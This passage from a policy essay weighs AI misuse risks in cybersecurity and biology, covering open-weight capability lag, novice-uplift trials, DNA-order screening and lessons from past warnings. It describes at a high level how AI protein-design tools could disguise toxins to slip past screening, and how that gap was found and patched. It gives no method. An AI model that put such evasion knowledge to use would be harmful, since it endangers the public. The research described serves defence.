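The NCSC expects open-weight models to gain similar abilities during 2027, because they trail the frontier by about four to six months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so open-weight models would catch up with it between March and May 2027. A utility that needs eight months to install a new tool would not finish by then, even if it started immediately.

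Most of the NCSC's advice concerns lasting defences. The NCSC recommends that organisations disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, replace those that nobody can maintain, and use passkeys, which stop a fake website from collecting a password. It also recommends patching whatever remains online within hours. Many organisations take weeks to patch, so disconnecting systems may be more realistic for small ones. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* also recommends reducing exposure to the internet and assuming that attackers will get in anyway.

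None of this advice is new, which suggests that work organisations do today will still be useful against better models. This supports part of the case for preparing now, but organisations could have done almost all of that work without adopting AI.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Biology is different because an attacker has to make something physical. Toner argued that the adaptation buffer for known pathogens had already begun, citing in part OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Researchers have since tested how much AI helps novices with practical laboratory work.

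*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

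With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI helped much more with work that people do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the other study, knowing what to do was evidently not enough for novices to complete the practical work.

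The difficulty of laboratory work gives society some protection, but that protection is accidental and may not last. Better models might coach people through the mistakes that stopped the trial's participants in 2025, and automated laboratories might do some of the manual work. The trial's models were more than a year old by December 2026, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. One expert judgement about AI in biology is already out of date. In April 2025, America's National Academy of Sciences said that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. *ADAPT* reports that researchers published the first working virus genomes written by AI five months later. The virus infects bacteria, and the genomes were still similar enough to natural ones for existing screening to detect them.

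### Biological defences that need their own funding

Wider use of chatbots would not by itself strengthen defences that people have to buy, install and staff. If every adult in a country started using a chatbot tomorrow, the companies that make DNA to order would not screen more orders, public health laboratories would not test more samples for new diseases, schools would not install air filters, and national stockpiles would not gain masks.

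A company that pays for computer security is at least partly protecting itself, but a DNA synthesis company that pays to screen its orders is mostly protecting strangers. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the expense and complexity of regulation have deterred international action on screening. The paper presents a free, automated screening system, which could reassure governments reluctant to put their own companies at a disadvantage. A free system removes much of the cost, but someone still has to make every company use it.

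Cleaning indoor air is the closest biological equivalent to fixing a software flaw, because a good filter removes airborne particles whether the virus they carry evolved naturally or was designed by AI. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, including air cleaning and protective equipment. Masks have the same advantage, but they deteriorate in storage, so a government that never renews its stockpile will eventually have less protection than it thinks. DNA screening and disease surveillance need more regular attention because the threats they must detect keep changing.

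Scientists use AI for biological defence. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes proteins that capture a dangerous agent to make it easier to detect, and others that bind to influenza or the virus that causes Covid-19 and might lead to treatments. Toner also expects AI to help with disease monitoring, and wants broadly protective vaccines and factories that can increase production quickly. AI could shorten vaccine design, but developers would still have to test the vaccine on people and make millions of doses. Even with AI, disease monitoring needs clinics to send samples.

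All of this is specialist work, which a country could fund even if few of its people used AI. Broad adoption may help indirectly, because customers' spending on chatbots funds better models that scientists can also use. The same models might also help attackers, so this benefit does not reliably favour defenders.

### A repair to DNA-order screening

Organised preparation has had a recent success in biology. Companies that make DNA use software to check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence. Researchers at Microsoft suspected that AI protein-design tools could disguise such sequences, and they found in computer simulations that most of their redesigned toxins might get past the software.

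Before publishing the weakness, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked discreetly with DNA companies and biosecurity experts for ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. They produced patches and distributed them to DNA companies around the world. In October 2025 they published their findings in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

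Open availability contributed to this repair, because the researchers used protein design tools anyone could download. But a few specialists looking for the danger were enough to find it, and millions of ordinary users would probably never have noticed it. The repair was also unusually easy to organise, because an industry body had set voluntary screening standards since 2009 and the remedy was a software update.

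The patched screening software still needs maintenance. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four patched systems against a more determined attempt at evasion. Two worked without changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers concluded that patched screening works against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. Its likely replacement would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but no such system was ready for use.

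### Gradual release and false confidence

Supporters of wide release can reply that fast progress is a reason to release models in small steps, so that society never faces a sudden jump it hasn't prepared for. The network tests complicate this reply because performance jumped between releases only months apart. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and both Astra models were on the market by late November. Over that period, the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100% of completed runs.

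A small improvement in a model can greatly increase its chance of completing an attack, because an attacker usually has to complete many steps in a row. If a model completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. The calculation is too simple, since a model can often retry a failed step, but it shows why releasing slightly better models each time does not guarantee that harm will grow gradually.

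The increase should be smoother across a whole society because some networks are much harder to attack than others. Irregular's results fit this pattern, with large gains on easy challenges and none at the top level. Weak organisations, such as town councils, would then suffer first. Their losses could warn better-defended organisations, such as banks, but the warning would come too late for the councils themselves.

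Experience with mild harms may also make people overconfident. A company that survived an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol might have thought its network was secure, even though a model released a few months later could break in. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each AI-assisted attack had a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be about a one-in-five chance that 30 attacks would pass without one. Even if attackers' models stayed the same, officials who had seen those 30 attacks could easily believe that the danger was exaggerated.

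Withholding models can also produce false confidence, because people who never see a dangerous capability may assume it doesn't exist and do nothing to prepare. The network tests and the DNA-screening project offer a way to avoid both problems, because in each case researchers learned about a weakness before criminals had used it to harm anyone. Governments can repeat such tests with every new frontier model, whether or not the public has access to it.

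### What people did after earlier warnings

Warnings have a mixed record of leading to lasting preparation. Zaremba describes cities that burned down and then created fire departments, hydrant networks and building codes. These cities made lasting changes, but only after disasters, and Zaremba does not count the cities that failed to learn. After Heartbleed, most operators fixed the flaw, but the warning did not lead more sites to adopt forward secrecy.

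Two outbreaks before Covid-19 affected countries' readiness for it in opposite ways. In 2015 a coronavirus called MERS killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law so that health officials could approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020 they approved the first commercial Covid-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case. The United States used most of the N95 masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, and the government still had not fully replaced the masks when Covid-19 arrived.

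Two cases can't establish how often countries learn from mild harms, and South Korea and the United States differ in many other ways. But the American case shows that even a pandemic that infected millions of people did not guarantee funding to refill the stockpile. South Korea's preparation lasted because the government had written it into law, so it did not depend on people staying worried for five years.
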